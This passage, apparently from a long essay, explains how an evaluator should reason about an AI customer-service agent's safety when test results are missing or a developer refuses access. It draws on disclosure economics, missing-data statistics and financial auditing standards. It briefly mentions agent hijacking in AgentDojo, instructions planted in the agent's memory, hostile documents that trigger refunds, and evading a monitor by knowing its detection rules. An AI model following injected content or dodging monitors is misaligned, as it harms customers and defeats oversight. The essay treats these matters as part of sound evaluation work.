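5. Everyone agrees on what counts as better, and the seller wants buyers to think well of the product. This is a fair description of a developer seeking approval.
6. Buyers follow the reasoning to its end and become as suspicious as it requires.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal data from a buyer but may not misreport it. The proof is short. Let q be the product's quality, x the salesman's data and r(x) the report. If the report left the buyer with a lower estimate than the data justified, the salesman would do better to reveal the data. So the estimate after the report must be at least as high as the estimate from the full data, whatever the data are:

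E[q | r(x)] ≥ E[q | x]

Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal the product's average quality. Under the inequality, the left side is never lower than the right, so if it were higher in some cases, its average would be higher too. The two sides are therefore always equal, and the report conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumes an extreme form of checking, in which the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

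Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those reported. This is milder than assuming the worst possible result. It suits a short safety report in which the developer chose which test results to include, provided the results are comparable.

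### Why some sound developers stay silent

The unravelling can stop early if disclosure has drawbacks. Suppose that disclosing the grade of its monitoring system is as bad for a developer as losing 1.2 grades in readers' estimation. Silence can then be stable for developers with grades 1 and 2. Readers assume that silent developers have an average grade of 1.5. A developer with a 2 would end up with the equivalent of 0.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, while a developer with a 3 would end up with 1.8, so it discloses. Readers who assumed that every silent developer had the lowest grade would be wrong half the time.

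Even when disclosure is no burden, a developer may withhold bad news if readers can't tell whether it has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Managers aren't hiding it from competitors, since it is not a trade secret. Dye's answer was that investors may not know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

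Suppose that 500 of 1,000 developers have never tested their monitoring and have no grade to report. The other 500 know their grade, with 100 at each of the five levels. If those with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the silent group has 700 developers and an average grade of about 2.6, because the untested systems average 3. A developer with a 2 gains by staying silent and a developer with a 3 does not, so no one has a reason to switch. If only 100 of the 1,000 had no result and the rest were spread evenly across the grades, the silent group's average would fall to about 1.7 and only developers with a 1 would stay silent.

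An evaluator can therefore learn something just by asking whether the developer has run its own tests on the component. "The developer has results but would not share them" is worse news than "the developer has no results", although the second may reveal a failure of diligence. In the model in Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. If evaluators routinely reported the developer's answer, developers with bad results would find it harder to pass as developers with no results.

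The same change can make disclosure more or less likely, depending on the reason for silence. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager facing investors who have information of their own. In the model, making shares easier to trade makes disclosure more likely if the obstacle is cost, but can make it less likely if investors doubt that the manager is informed. The model concerns share prices, so its predictions may not carry over to safety reports, but it is a reason to find out which obstacle is at work before trying to remove it.

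### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In practice, people often infer too little from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple two-player game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the undisclosed information.

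Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their predictions were accurate. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many thought the undisclosed information was more favourable than it was, and senders took advantage of this mistake.

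Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports are probably in a similar position, since they seldom learn what a missing test would have shown. In the example where disclosure is costly, a reader who ignores the silence will assume that silent developers have the overall average grade of 3, twice their actual average of 1.5. Real readers would know much that a two-player game leaves out, including the developer's reputation and stated reasons, but an evaluator still should not expect them to work out what a refusal means from a blank row.

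### Legitimate grounds for refusal

Developers can have good reasons for refusing access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify the security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model. For example, an intruder might steal the model through an evaluator's account, or use what the evaluator can see to reconstruct its capabilities. Evaluators may also expose confidential material by accident or still have valid credentials after a project ends. Google, which has an interest in the findings, helped to pay for the work, but the risks are plausible, and Hurel and colleagues want to make access more secure rather than reduce it.

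Privacy is a concern for the customer-service agent because its monitoring system stores conversations that may contain addresses, payment problems and complaints. The retailer's customers never agreed to let an outside evaluator read them. The detection rules are also sensitive, because anyone who knew exactly what triggers an alert could avoid triggering it.

Disclosure can also be costly when it reveals trade secrets. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers who can make verifiable announcements disclose some information and withhold the rest. Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings. The design of a monitoring system may well be proprietary, but the share of planted abuse that the system catches is much less useful to a competitor. Trade secrecy can therefore explain why a developer withholds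 the design, but withholding the catch rate as well needs another explanation.

A developer can easily give a reason for refusing access, so the scope of the refusal matters as much as the stated reason. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as limiting how long the evaluator has access and granting access only to what the evaluator needs. If a developer offers access on those terms, it has shown that its concern is about security. The concern is less convincing if the developer rejects every workable arrangement, though a small company may lack the staff to supervise a visiting evaluator.

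A good reason for refusing access makes the refusal less suspicious because the reason applies to sound components too. If privacy led developers to refuse access to 55 per cent of sound monitoring systems and 60 per cent of flawed ones, a refusal would raise the chance of a flaw only from 10 to 11 per cent. But the evaluator would still not know whether this monitoring system works, and abuse would harm customers just as much if it did not.

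### Scoring an unstated safeguard as zero

Some assessors give the lowest possible score when a document does not mention something. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) assessed the public documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each document from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, and gave 0 per cent for any criterion it did not mention. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

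Zero is a fair measure of what the companies have publicly committed to do, because nobody can hold a company to a promise it didn't make. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria they thought companies should document publicly, and they left out other publications because a research paper might describe a practice the company has since dropped. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but that alone does not show that the company still does it.

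Zero is too low an estimate of what companies do. It would be right only if every company with a safeguard mentioned it. Suppose half of all companies have a safeguard, half of those mention it, and no company falsely claims to have it. Then a third of the companies that don't mention the safeguard have it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them. They say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

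The premises of the unravelling argument are also weak here. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may create legal liability, and a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company with a good safeguard may therefore prefer not to write it down. It may also get little credit for doing so, because outsiders often can't verify the claim.

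What an assessment measures can change how companies compare. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, while other assessments also consider things like published safety research.

An average score also doesn't show how much of a shortfall comes from criteria the document doesn't address. With equal weights, a company's document could score 18 per cent by addressing 36 per cent of the criteria moderately well, at 50 per cent each, or 72 per cent of them poorly, at 25 per cent each. In the first case the company needs to explain what it left out, while in the second it needs to improve what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues published their score and reasoning for each of the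 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can work out the difference themselves. Reporting the share of unaddressed criteria beside the overall score would spare them that work.

Penalising silence can still be justified. If readers are as trusting as the receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a company can benefit from saying nothing, and a score of zero removes that benefit. The penalty works best if assessors announce it in advance and describe it as "no credit without evidence". The retailer could apply the same rule to the customer-service agent by not counting the monitoring system as a protection until someone has examined it. The evaluator would still label the system "access refused", not "failed".

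## Calculating how bad the missing results could be

When a developer refuses access to a component, the evaluator has no results to calculate with. But the voice test of the customer-service agent stopped partway through, so it produced some results. Suppose that 8 of the 820 finished attacks succeeded, and that the retailer will accept the voice interface if no more than 2 per cent of the 1,000 planned attacks would succeed. The rate among the finished attacks is 0.98 per cent, about half the limit, but 180 attacks have no result. Survey statisticians, economists and drug regulators have developed ways to calculate how much difference missing results could make.

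### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives worst-case bounds from a basic rule of probability. The overall success rate is an average of the rates among finished and missing attacks, weighted by the share of attacks in each group:

overall rate = (rate if finished × share finished) + (rate if missing × share missing)

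For the voice test, with *m* standing for the unknown rate among the missing attacks, this becomes:

overall rate = (8/820 × 0.82) + (*m* × 0.18) = 0.008 + 0.18*m*

An evaluator who assumes nothing about the missing attacks knows only that *m* lies between 0 and 1. If none would have succeeded, the overall rate is 0.8 per cent. If all would have succeeded, it is 18.8 per cent. In any test that records success or failure, the gap between these bounds equals the share of trials that are missing, which here is 18 percentage points.

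When failures are rare, missing results can raise the failure rate much more than they can lower it. The missing attacks could raise the voice interface's rate of 0.98 per cent by almost 18 percentage points, but could lower it by less than a fifth of a point. Safety tests often look for rare failures, so their bounds are usually uneven in this way.

By the same arithmetic, some published scores are consistent with a wide range of pass rates. If 27 per cent of an agent's trials were excluded, roughly the share that *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out, and the agent passed half of the rest, its pass rate over all the trials could be anywhere from 36.5 to 63.5 per cent.

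Decisions about which runs to count can also change a score. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack AI agents. The attack success rate for Gemini 2.0 was 20.8 per cent by the published method and 14.1 per cent when every run was counted. If both figures rest on the same successful attacks, the published one leaves out about a third of the runs. Without knowing how those runs ended, one could say only that the rate was between 14 and 46 per cent.

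### How many missing attacks would have to succeed

In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator works backwards from the limit to find how many of the missing attacks would have to succeed to exceed it. The limit here is 2 per cent of 1,000 attacks, or 20, and 8 of the finished attacks succeeded. The voice interface therefore exceeds the limit if more than 12 of the 180 missing attacks would have succeeded. That is a rate of 6.7 per cent, nearly seven times the rate among the finished attacks.

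| Successes among the 180 missing attacks | Rate among the missing attacks | Rate over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 18 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 90 | 50% | 9.8% |
| 180 | 100% | 18.8% |

The evaluator then only has to judge whether a rate above 6.7 per cent is plausible, which is easier than estimating the rate. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends this approach to researchers who struggle to assign values to their assumptions.

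The best argument against such a high rate would be that the evaluator shuffled the attacks before starting and that the software crashed for an unrelated reason, such as a full disk. The finished attacks would then be a random 820 of the 1,000. If 21 of the 1,000 would have succeeded, just enough to exceed the limit, the chance of finding eight or fewer among those 820 is less than one in 100,000. Even if the attack in progress caused the crash, the other 179 results are missing only because those attacks came later in a shuffled list.

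The argument fails if the gaps came from 180 separate crashes scattered through the test. A successful attack might make the agent talk for an hour, or issue a refund command that the test software cannot read. The software would then crash mainly on successful attacks, and the finished trials would be mostly failed ones. Shuffling would not help, because a successful attack would crash the software wherever it came. The success rate among the missing attacks could then be close to 100 per cent, and 18.8 per cent would be a realistic estimate of the overall rate.

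If an attack crashes the agent itself, the evaluator may not need to treat the result as missing. Similarly, drug regulators let a trial count a patient who stops treatment because of its toxicity as a treatment failure, under the international guideline ICH E9(R1), published in the United States as the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, gives a model zero if it runs out of steps without submitting an answer, but drops runs that an outside fault interrupted.

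Evaluators should not assume that every interrupted run would have failed. *Benchmarks as Software* graded timed-out trials on the state the agent left behind, and 11.8 per cent of them passed. If the task had been to break into a computer, an evaluator who scored every time-out as harmless would have missed those successes.

Evaluators can use the finished trials to judge how bad the missing results could plausibly be. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* does this with simulated patient questionnaires. The treatment's apparent benefit would disappear if non-responders in the treatment group were 7.2 points worse off than the statistical model predicted. The observed differences between responders and non-responders were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so the authors thought 7.2 might be barely plausible. In the voice test, if the most effective kind of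 attack among the 820 succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, an average of 6.7 per cent across the missing attacks would be hard to believe unless the attacks had caused the crashes.

### Filling in the missing results

Evaluators often know something about a missing trial, such as which kind of attack it was. Multiple imputation uses this information to fill in the missing results several times over:

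1. The evaluator fits a statistical model to the finished trials, predicting success from whatever the log records about every attack.
2. The model generates a random result for each missing attack, with allowance for uncertainty about the model itself.
3. The evaluator repeats the second step to produce several complete sets of 1,000 results.
4. The estimate is the average rate across the sets, and its margin of error reflects the variation both within and between them.

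Suppose five rounds of imputation put 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4 successes among the missing voice attacks. The overall rates are then 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, with an average of 1.0 per cent. The rule for combining *k* sets is:

total variance = average variance within sets + (1 + 1/*k*) × variance between sets

This gives a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. An evaluator who filled in the missing results only once and treated the filled-in values as real would get about 0.31, which is too small. For this reason, the US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends against relying on a single filled-in value, such as a patient's last recorded measurement, unless doing so is scientifically justified.

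If the evaluator knows nothing about the individual attacks, imputation adds little to the simple rate of 0.98 per cent. It helps more when the evaluator knows that the missing attacks differed in kind from the finished ones. Suppose 700 of the finished attacks used an ordinary voice and 2 succeeded, while 120 imitated a member of staff and 6 succeeded. If 80 of the 180 missing attacks were imitations, the evaluator should expect about four successes among them and almost none among the other 100. The estimated success rate for all 1,000 attacks then rises to 1.2 per cent.

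Ordinary imputation assumes that missing attacks would have succeeded as often as finished attacks with the same recorded characteristics, which is Rubin's "missing at random". Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. A test that runs attacks in random order and is cut short by an unrelated fault comes close to such an experiment, but a test whose attacks crash the software does not.

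To test the assumption, an evaluator can make the imputed results deliberately worse and see when the conclusion changes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the National Research Council suggests shifting the logarithm of the odds by an amount Δ:

log odds if missing = log odds if finished + Δ

When Δ is zero, the missing attacks succeed at the same rate as the finished ones. A Δ of 0.69 doubles the missing attacks' odds of success and brings the voice interface's overall rate to about 1.15 per cent. A Δ of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five and gives an overall rate of about 1.6 per cent. The overall rate reaches 2 per cent when Δ is about 1.98, which multiplies the odds by 7.25. This is the same tipping point as before, since 12 successes to 168 failures among the missing attacks is 7.25 times the odds of 8 to 812 among the finished ones.

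The finished trials contain no information about the right value of Δ. *Remiod* (2022), a paper on imputing yes-or-no and ranked outcomes, therefore calls a result robust only if the tipping point is large and implausible. Evaluators who choose the range of Δ after seeing the results may choose one that protects their conclusion, so *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends setting the rules for this choice before seeing them. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the sensitivity analyses planned for the evoke and evoke+ trials included adding penalties to imputed values until the main conclusion changed.

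The same method can test simple conventions for handling missing results. Some stop-smoking trials count everyone who cannot be reached as still smoking. In *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) treated this convention as one of many possible assumptions and tried a range of them on two trials, with 489 and 1,758 participants. The estimated benefits changed considerably under quite extreme assumptions. AI evaluators who count every crash as a failed attack could test that convention in the same way.

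The National Research Council says that researchers reporting a trial should be required to examine how sensitive the results are to assumptions about missing data. The FDA guidance advises researchers to specify these analyses beforehand, to vary the assumptions systematically so that readers can see which ones matter, and to record why data are missing. It also warns that a method may be unacceptable for decision-making if researchers cannot properly explore how its assumptions might fail.

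### Sampling error is a separate problem

A test with no missing results can still give an uncertain answer, because it tries only some of the attacks that people might make. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule for complications they have not yet seen. If none of *n* trials fails, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

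The rule estimates how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures became surprising. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, if the agent's text chat withstood 300 written attacks, the limit would be 1 per cent. The exact calculation is better for smaller samples. For 20 components with no false alarms, it gives Zhu and Chang's limit of 13.9 per cent, while 3/*n* gives 15 per cent.

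The limit applies only to the kind of trial in the sample. Three hundred written attacks with no failures provide no limit for spoken attacks, and none for the agent's memory, where *n* is zero.

More trials reduce sampling error but not the uncertainty from missing results. With 8 successes in 820 finished attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.9 per cent if those attacks are representative. If the test were ten times larger, with the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The worst-case bounds would still be 0.8 and 18.8 per cent, because 18 per cent of the results would still be missing.

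The tipping point can be much closer once sampling uncertainty is included as well as the missing results. Suppose the retailer cares about spoken attacks in general, not just these 1,000, and wants the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 2 per cent. Four successes among the 180 missing attacks would then be too many, since 12 successes in 1,000 trials give an upper limit of about 2.1 per cent. Four out of 180 is a little over twice the success rate among the finished attacks, which is much harder to dismiss than seven times that rate. The evaluator should agree with the retailer beforehand whether the 2 per cent limit applies to the rate in these 1,000 attacks or to the upper end of the confidence interval.

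The evaluator can also use the rule of three when checking the missing trials themselves. The National Research Council urges investigators to consider following up all or a random sample of the people who drop out of a trial. For the voice test, the evaluator could repair the software and run a random sample of 60 missing attacks. If none succeeded, the upper limit on the missing attacks' success rate would be about 5 per cent, below the 6.7 per cent needed to put the original 1,000 over the limit. If some of the 60 crashed the software again, that would be evidence that the attacks were causing the crashes.

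### Components with no results at all

The agent's persistent memory and misuse monitoring have no trials to count, so any estimate has to come from outside the evaluation, such as experience with similar products. Suppose that experience suggests a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw in each. The chance that at least one is flawed then depends on how the two flaws are related:

| Relationship between the flaws | Chance that at least one component is flawed |
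|---|---|
| They always occur together | 5% |
| They are independent | 9.75% |
| They never occur together | 10% |

The figure for independent flaws is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95). The other two are the lowest and highest possible values, which Manski traces to work by the logician George Boole in 1854 and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951. A careless development team might well build both components badly, which would bring the answer closer to 5 per cent but make it more likely that both are flawed at once. That could be worse for customers than either flaw alone.

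The range widens quickly as the number of unassessed components grows. If each of ten components has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is between 5 and 50 per cent. If the flaws are independent, it is about 40 per cent.

These numbers are only as reliable as the starting estimate of 5 per cent. The developer refused access to the monitoring system. If developers refuse access to flawed systems three times as often as to sound ones, the refusal raises the chance that this one is flawed from 5 to about 14 per cent. The chance that at least one of the two components is flawed would then be between 14 and 19 per cent. An evaluator with no basis for a starting estimate can say only that the chance is between 0 and 100 per cent.

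### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide. According to Manski, William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar approach to incomplete surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero. A retailer who learned only that between 0.8 and 18.8 per cent of attacks succeed might reasonably find that range too wide to be useful.

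Sometimes the bounds are narrow enough to settle the matter. If only 12 of the 1,000 voice results had been missing, with 8 successes among the other 988, the success rate could not have exceeded 2 per cent, even if all 12 missing attacks had succeeded. Some conclusions can also hold when the bounds are wide. Qin and Tong calculated AgentDojo results in five ways, three of them disputed. Claude 3.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the three models under all five methods, although two of the methods reversed the order of the other two models.

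When the limit lies between the bounds, the evaluator can narrow them with assumptions weaker than "the missing trials are just like the others". For example, if the evaluator can defend the claim that the missing attacks would have succeeded at most three times as often as the finished ones, the upper bound falls from 18.8 to 1.3 per cent. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", however, stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Starting from the widest bounds lets readers see how much of the precision comes from the assumption.

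Combining several incomplete tests can also narrow the range of possible results. Manski gives an example of three doctors whose records put patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent, and 50 to 100 per cent. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50 and 60 per cent. An evaluator could do this with voice tests run on different software, as long as the attacks and the agent were equivalent in each.

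An AI model could also predict the missing results. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses such predictions to tighten bounds, even when the predictions are not very accurate. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, simple predictions by language models narrowed the intervals by about 89 per cent on average. A similar reduction would bring the voice test's bounds from 18 points apart to about 2, but the predictions might be much less informative about spoken attacks.

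The National Research Council advises readers to give little weight to analyses that rest on extreme assumptions, which is a good reason not to treat 18.8 per cent as a forecast. It also mentions averaging over the possible assumptions when there is reliable prior information about them. But an average can hide a serious risk. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the missing attacks resemble the finished ones and a 10 per cent chance that half of them would have succeeded. The average overall success rate is then about 1.9 per cent, just within the limit, despite the 10 per cent chance that the true rate is 9.8 per cent.

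According to the National Research Council, one sign that missing data have ruined a clinical trial is that the share of missing results is two or three times the difference in success rates between the groups. The voice test has no second group, but the margin between its observed rate and the limit serves a similar purpose. That margin is about one percentage point and 18 per cent of the results are missing, so the evaluator's conclusion depends almost entirely on why the software crashed. If the evaluator cannot determine the cause from the logs, they should repair the software and run the missing attacks.

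## How financial auditors qualify or disclaim an opinion

The retailer wants a verdict on the agent even if the evaluator never learns why the voice software crashed or whether the monitoring works. Financial auditors have long had to reach conclusions without all the evidence. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor states whether the accounts give a fair picture, sometimes after a fire has destroyed records or the managers have refused to hand them over. Auditors choose from a small set of conclusions with fixed meanings, so readers can tell whether evidence was missing and how much that mattered.

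Many countries use auditing standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, known as ISA 705, sets the rules for incomplete evidence. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 3105* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### Two causes and two degrees

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no important errors gives an unmodified opinion, often called a clean opinion. Otherwise, the auditor decides whether evidence is lacking or the financial statements contain important errors, and how much of the statements the problem affects.

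| What went wrong | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors in the accounts | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error is *material* if it is large or serious enough to change a reader's decision, and *pervasive* if it is so widespread or fundamental that nobody can rely on the conclusion as a whole. A *qualified opinion* is a favourable conclusion with a stated exception. In an *adverse opinion*, the auditor concludes that the accounts do not give a fair picture. A *scope limitation* occurs when auditors cannot obtain evidence they need. In a *disclaimer of opinion*, the auditor formally states that they reach no conclusion because too much evidence is missing.

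When evidence is missing, the auditor judges the possible effect of undetected errors. In the voice test, for example, the retailer's limit lies between the worst-case bounds, so the gap in evidence is material unless other evidence narrows the bounds.

The wording of a qualified opinion depends on the reason for it. An auditor who found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, while one who lacked evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. The PCAOB does not allow "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that phrase describes only the auditor's work, and readers need to know what might be wrong with the accounts. Both boards also reject "subject to" as too weak. Under the US standard, the auditor has to describe the limitation in the audit report and can't leave it to a note in the client's accounts.

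Under AS 3105, an auditor who believes that the accounts contain material errors must give a qualified or adverse opinion rather than a disclaimer. An auditor who disclaims for lack of evidence must still report any other problem they know about. Similarly, if the evaluator had caught the customer-service agent issuing unauthorised refunds, the evaluator should have reported it even though the developer refused to open its monitoring system.

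### How far a gap spreads

The IAASB treats effects as pervasive in any of three situations:

- The effects are "not confined to specific elements, accounts or items". Missing sales records, for example, cast doubt on revenue, profit, tax and the money customers owe.
- The effects fall on one item, but that item is or could be "a substantial proportion" of the accounts. A shipping company that owns a single ship and little else would have such an item.
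- The effects concern an explanatory disclosure that is "fundamental to users' understanding", such as a warning that the company may not survive the year.

The number of gaps therefore does not determine whether an auditor qualifies or disclaims an opinion. In one of the model reports in ISA 705, the auditor disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing about just one element of the accounts. In another, the auditor cannot get evidence about a foreign associate but only qualifies the opinion, because the possible effects on the accounts are more limited.

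To see how far a gap reaches, an auditor traces where the missing figure goes. The PCAOB gives the example of auditors who took on a company too late to watch it count its stock at the end of the previous year. That count is the opening stock for the new year, and it feeds into profit:

cost of goods sold = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

If the opening inventory figure was $2 million too high, the cost of goods sold is also $2 million too high and profit before tax is $2 million too low. The error doesn't affect the year-end balance sheet, which uses a new count that the auditors have checked. In the PCAOB's example, the auditors disclaim an opinion on that year's income and cash flows but give a clean opinion on the year-end balance sheet.

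ISA 705 groups scope limitations by cause. They can arise from circumstances beyond the company's control, such as the destruction of records, from the nature or timing of the auditor's work, or from limits imposed by management, such as a ban on watching the stock count. An evaluator can group the gaps in the customer-service agent's evaluation in the same way.

| Gap in the agent's evaluation | Cause, in auditors' terms | Likely opinion if this were the only gap |
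|---|---|---|
| Last 180 voice trials | Nature of the evaluator's work | Clean if the logs show an unrelated crash, otherwise qualified |
| Persistent memory | Timing of the evaluator's work | Qualified |
| Misuse monitoring | Limit imposed by the developer | Disclaimer |

The evaluator can give a clean opinion on voice despite the crash because, under ISA 705, being unable to carry out a procedure is not a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. The gap in monitoring is the most serious because the monitoring system is supposed to watch every conversation, so a fault in it could let abuse of any other component go unnoticed. The entry for memory is debatable because an attacker who planted an instruction there might influence refunds and answers in many later conversations. An evaluator who thought this likely would call that gap pervasive too.

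Under ISA 705, an auditor also disclaims an opinion when there is enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, but the uncertainties might interact in ways that prevent an overall opinion. The IAASB expects this only in "extremely rare circumstances". Such interactions may be less rare in AI systems. The agent's document retrieval and refund tools could each pass their own tests, and a hostile document could still make the agent issue a refund.

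### When management blocks access

Managers may restrict an audit after the auditor has accepted the work. If the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor has to follow a fixed sequence under ISA 705:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board of directors.
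3. The auditor looks for another way to get the evidence.
4. If there is none, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion.
5. If the possible effects are also pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where this is practicable and the law allows it, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors found that would have led to a modified opinion. The auditor may also have to explain the withdrawal to a regulator or to the company's owners. An auditor who has nearly finished the audit may complete what they can, issue a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw.

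In the agent's case, the engineer who refused access to the monitoring system may not be the person who makes the final decision. Raising the refusal with the developer's board would show whether the company as a whole supports it, and would let directors offer a compromise, such as supervised access to a sample of alerts.

A disclaimer suits AI evaluation better than withdrawal does. A company listed in the United States has to announce when its auditor leaves. But if an AI evaluator leaves under a confidential contract, the public may never learn that an evaluation began. Readers of a disclaimer at least learn that someone tried to assess the system and could not get the evidence.

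The PCAOB is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client than about those caused by circumstances. When circumstances prevent a procedure, the auditor weighs its importance in choosing between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer, but when the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. ISA 705 applies the same test of pervasiveness whatever the cause, though the IAASB adds that restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and the decision to keep the client.

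The stricter rule makes sense because a manager who knows which accounts are false can withhold the records for exactly those accounts, so the missing evidence is not random. The rule also removes an incentive to withhold records, since a company facing an adverse opinion could otherwise get a qualified one by refusing to provide them.

The argument against the rule is that developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting customers' privacy. The word "ordinarily" gives a US auditor some discretion in such cases. A disclaimer also doesn't imply wrongdoing, because the auditor lacks the evidence even when the refusal is justified.

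### Why a disclaimed report leaves out the good news

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole must not give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. The IAASB considers that a contradiction. The PCAOB calls such statements piecemeal opinions and bars them because they tend to "overshadow or contradict" the disclaimer. US auditors who disclaim should not list the procedures they carried out. They also write that they "were engaged to audit" the accounts, because "have audited" would suggest that they had finished.

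The opening-stock example fits this rule, because the auditors disclaim an opinion on one year's income and cash flows, not on the accounts as a whole.

The way people read reports gives the rule some support. A report that lists seven passes but gives no conclusion looks mostly favourable, and the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin suggests that people are too trusting about what they don't see. The auditor may also have checked only the parts that management was happy to show.

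Under the auditors' rule, an AI evaluator who disclaimed an opinion would withhold seven findings that the retailer had paid for. The retailer can use the finding that the agent resists written attacks whether or not the monitoring works. For instance, it could limit the agent to text chat or build its own monitoring.

Auditors can avoid this loss by agreeing on a narrower task at the start. A client may ask for an opinion on the balance sheet alone, and the PCAOB does not count this as a scope limitation if the auditor has full access to the information behind the balance sheet. Readers can then see the narrow scope in the opinion, and the auditor and client chose it before they knew which parts would pass. An AI evaluator could likewise agree in advance to give a separate conclusion on each of the ten components, with no overall verdict.

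### The same disclaimer, two different consequences

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, does not accept accounts with a disclaimed opinion, because its rules require the auditor to express an opinion and in a disclaimer the auditor states that they have none. A company that cannot file acceptable accounts has broken its duty to report to investors and risks losing its stock-exchange listing.

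Qualified opinions and disclaimers are very rare among US companies. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) examined 19,273 audit opinions from 1996 to 1998 and found 13 disclaimers and 11 qualified opinions. One reason is the SEC's position, which gives managers a strong incentive to find missing evidence before the auditor signs, though there are probably others.

The US Department of Defense has had a very different experience. Its first full audit was in 2018, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records a disclaimer in each of the eight annual audits up to the 2025 financial year. The department's inspector general explained the most recent of these in DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026): the department and its components could not provide enough reliable evidence. (The initials stand for the Department of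 War, the department's secondary name, and its Office of Inspector General.)

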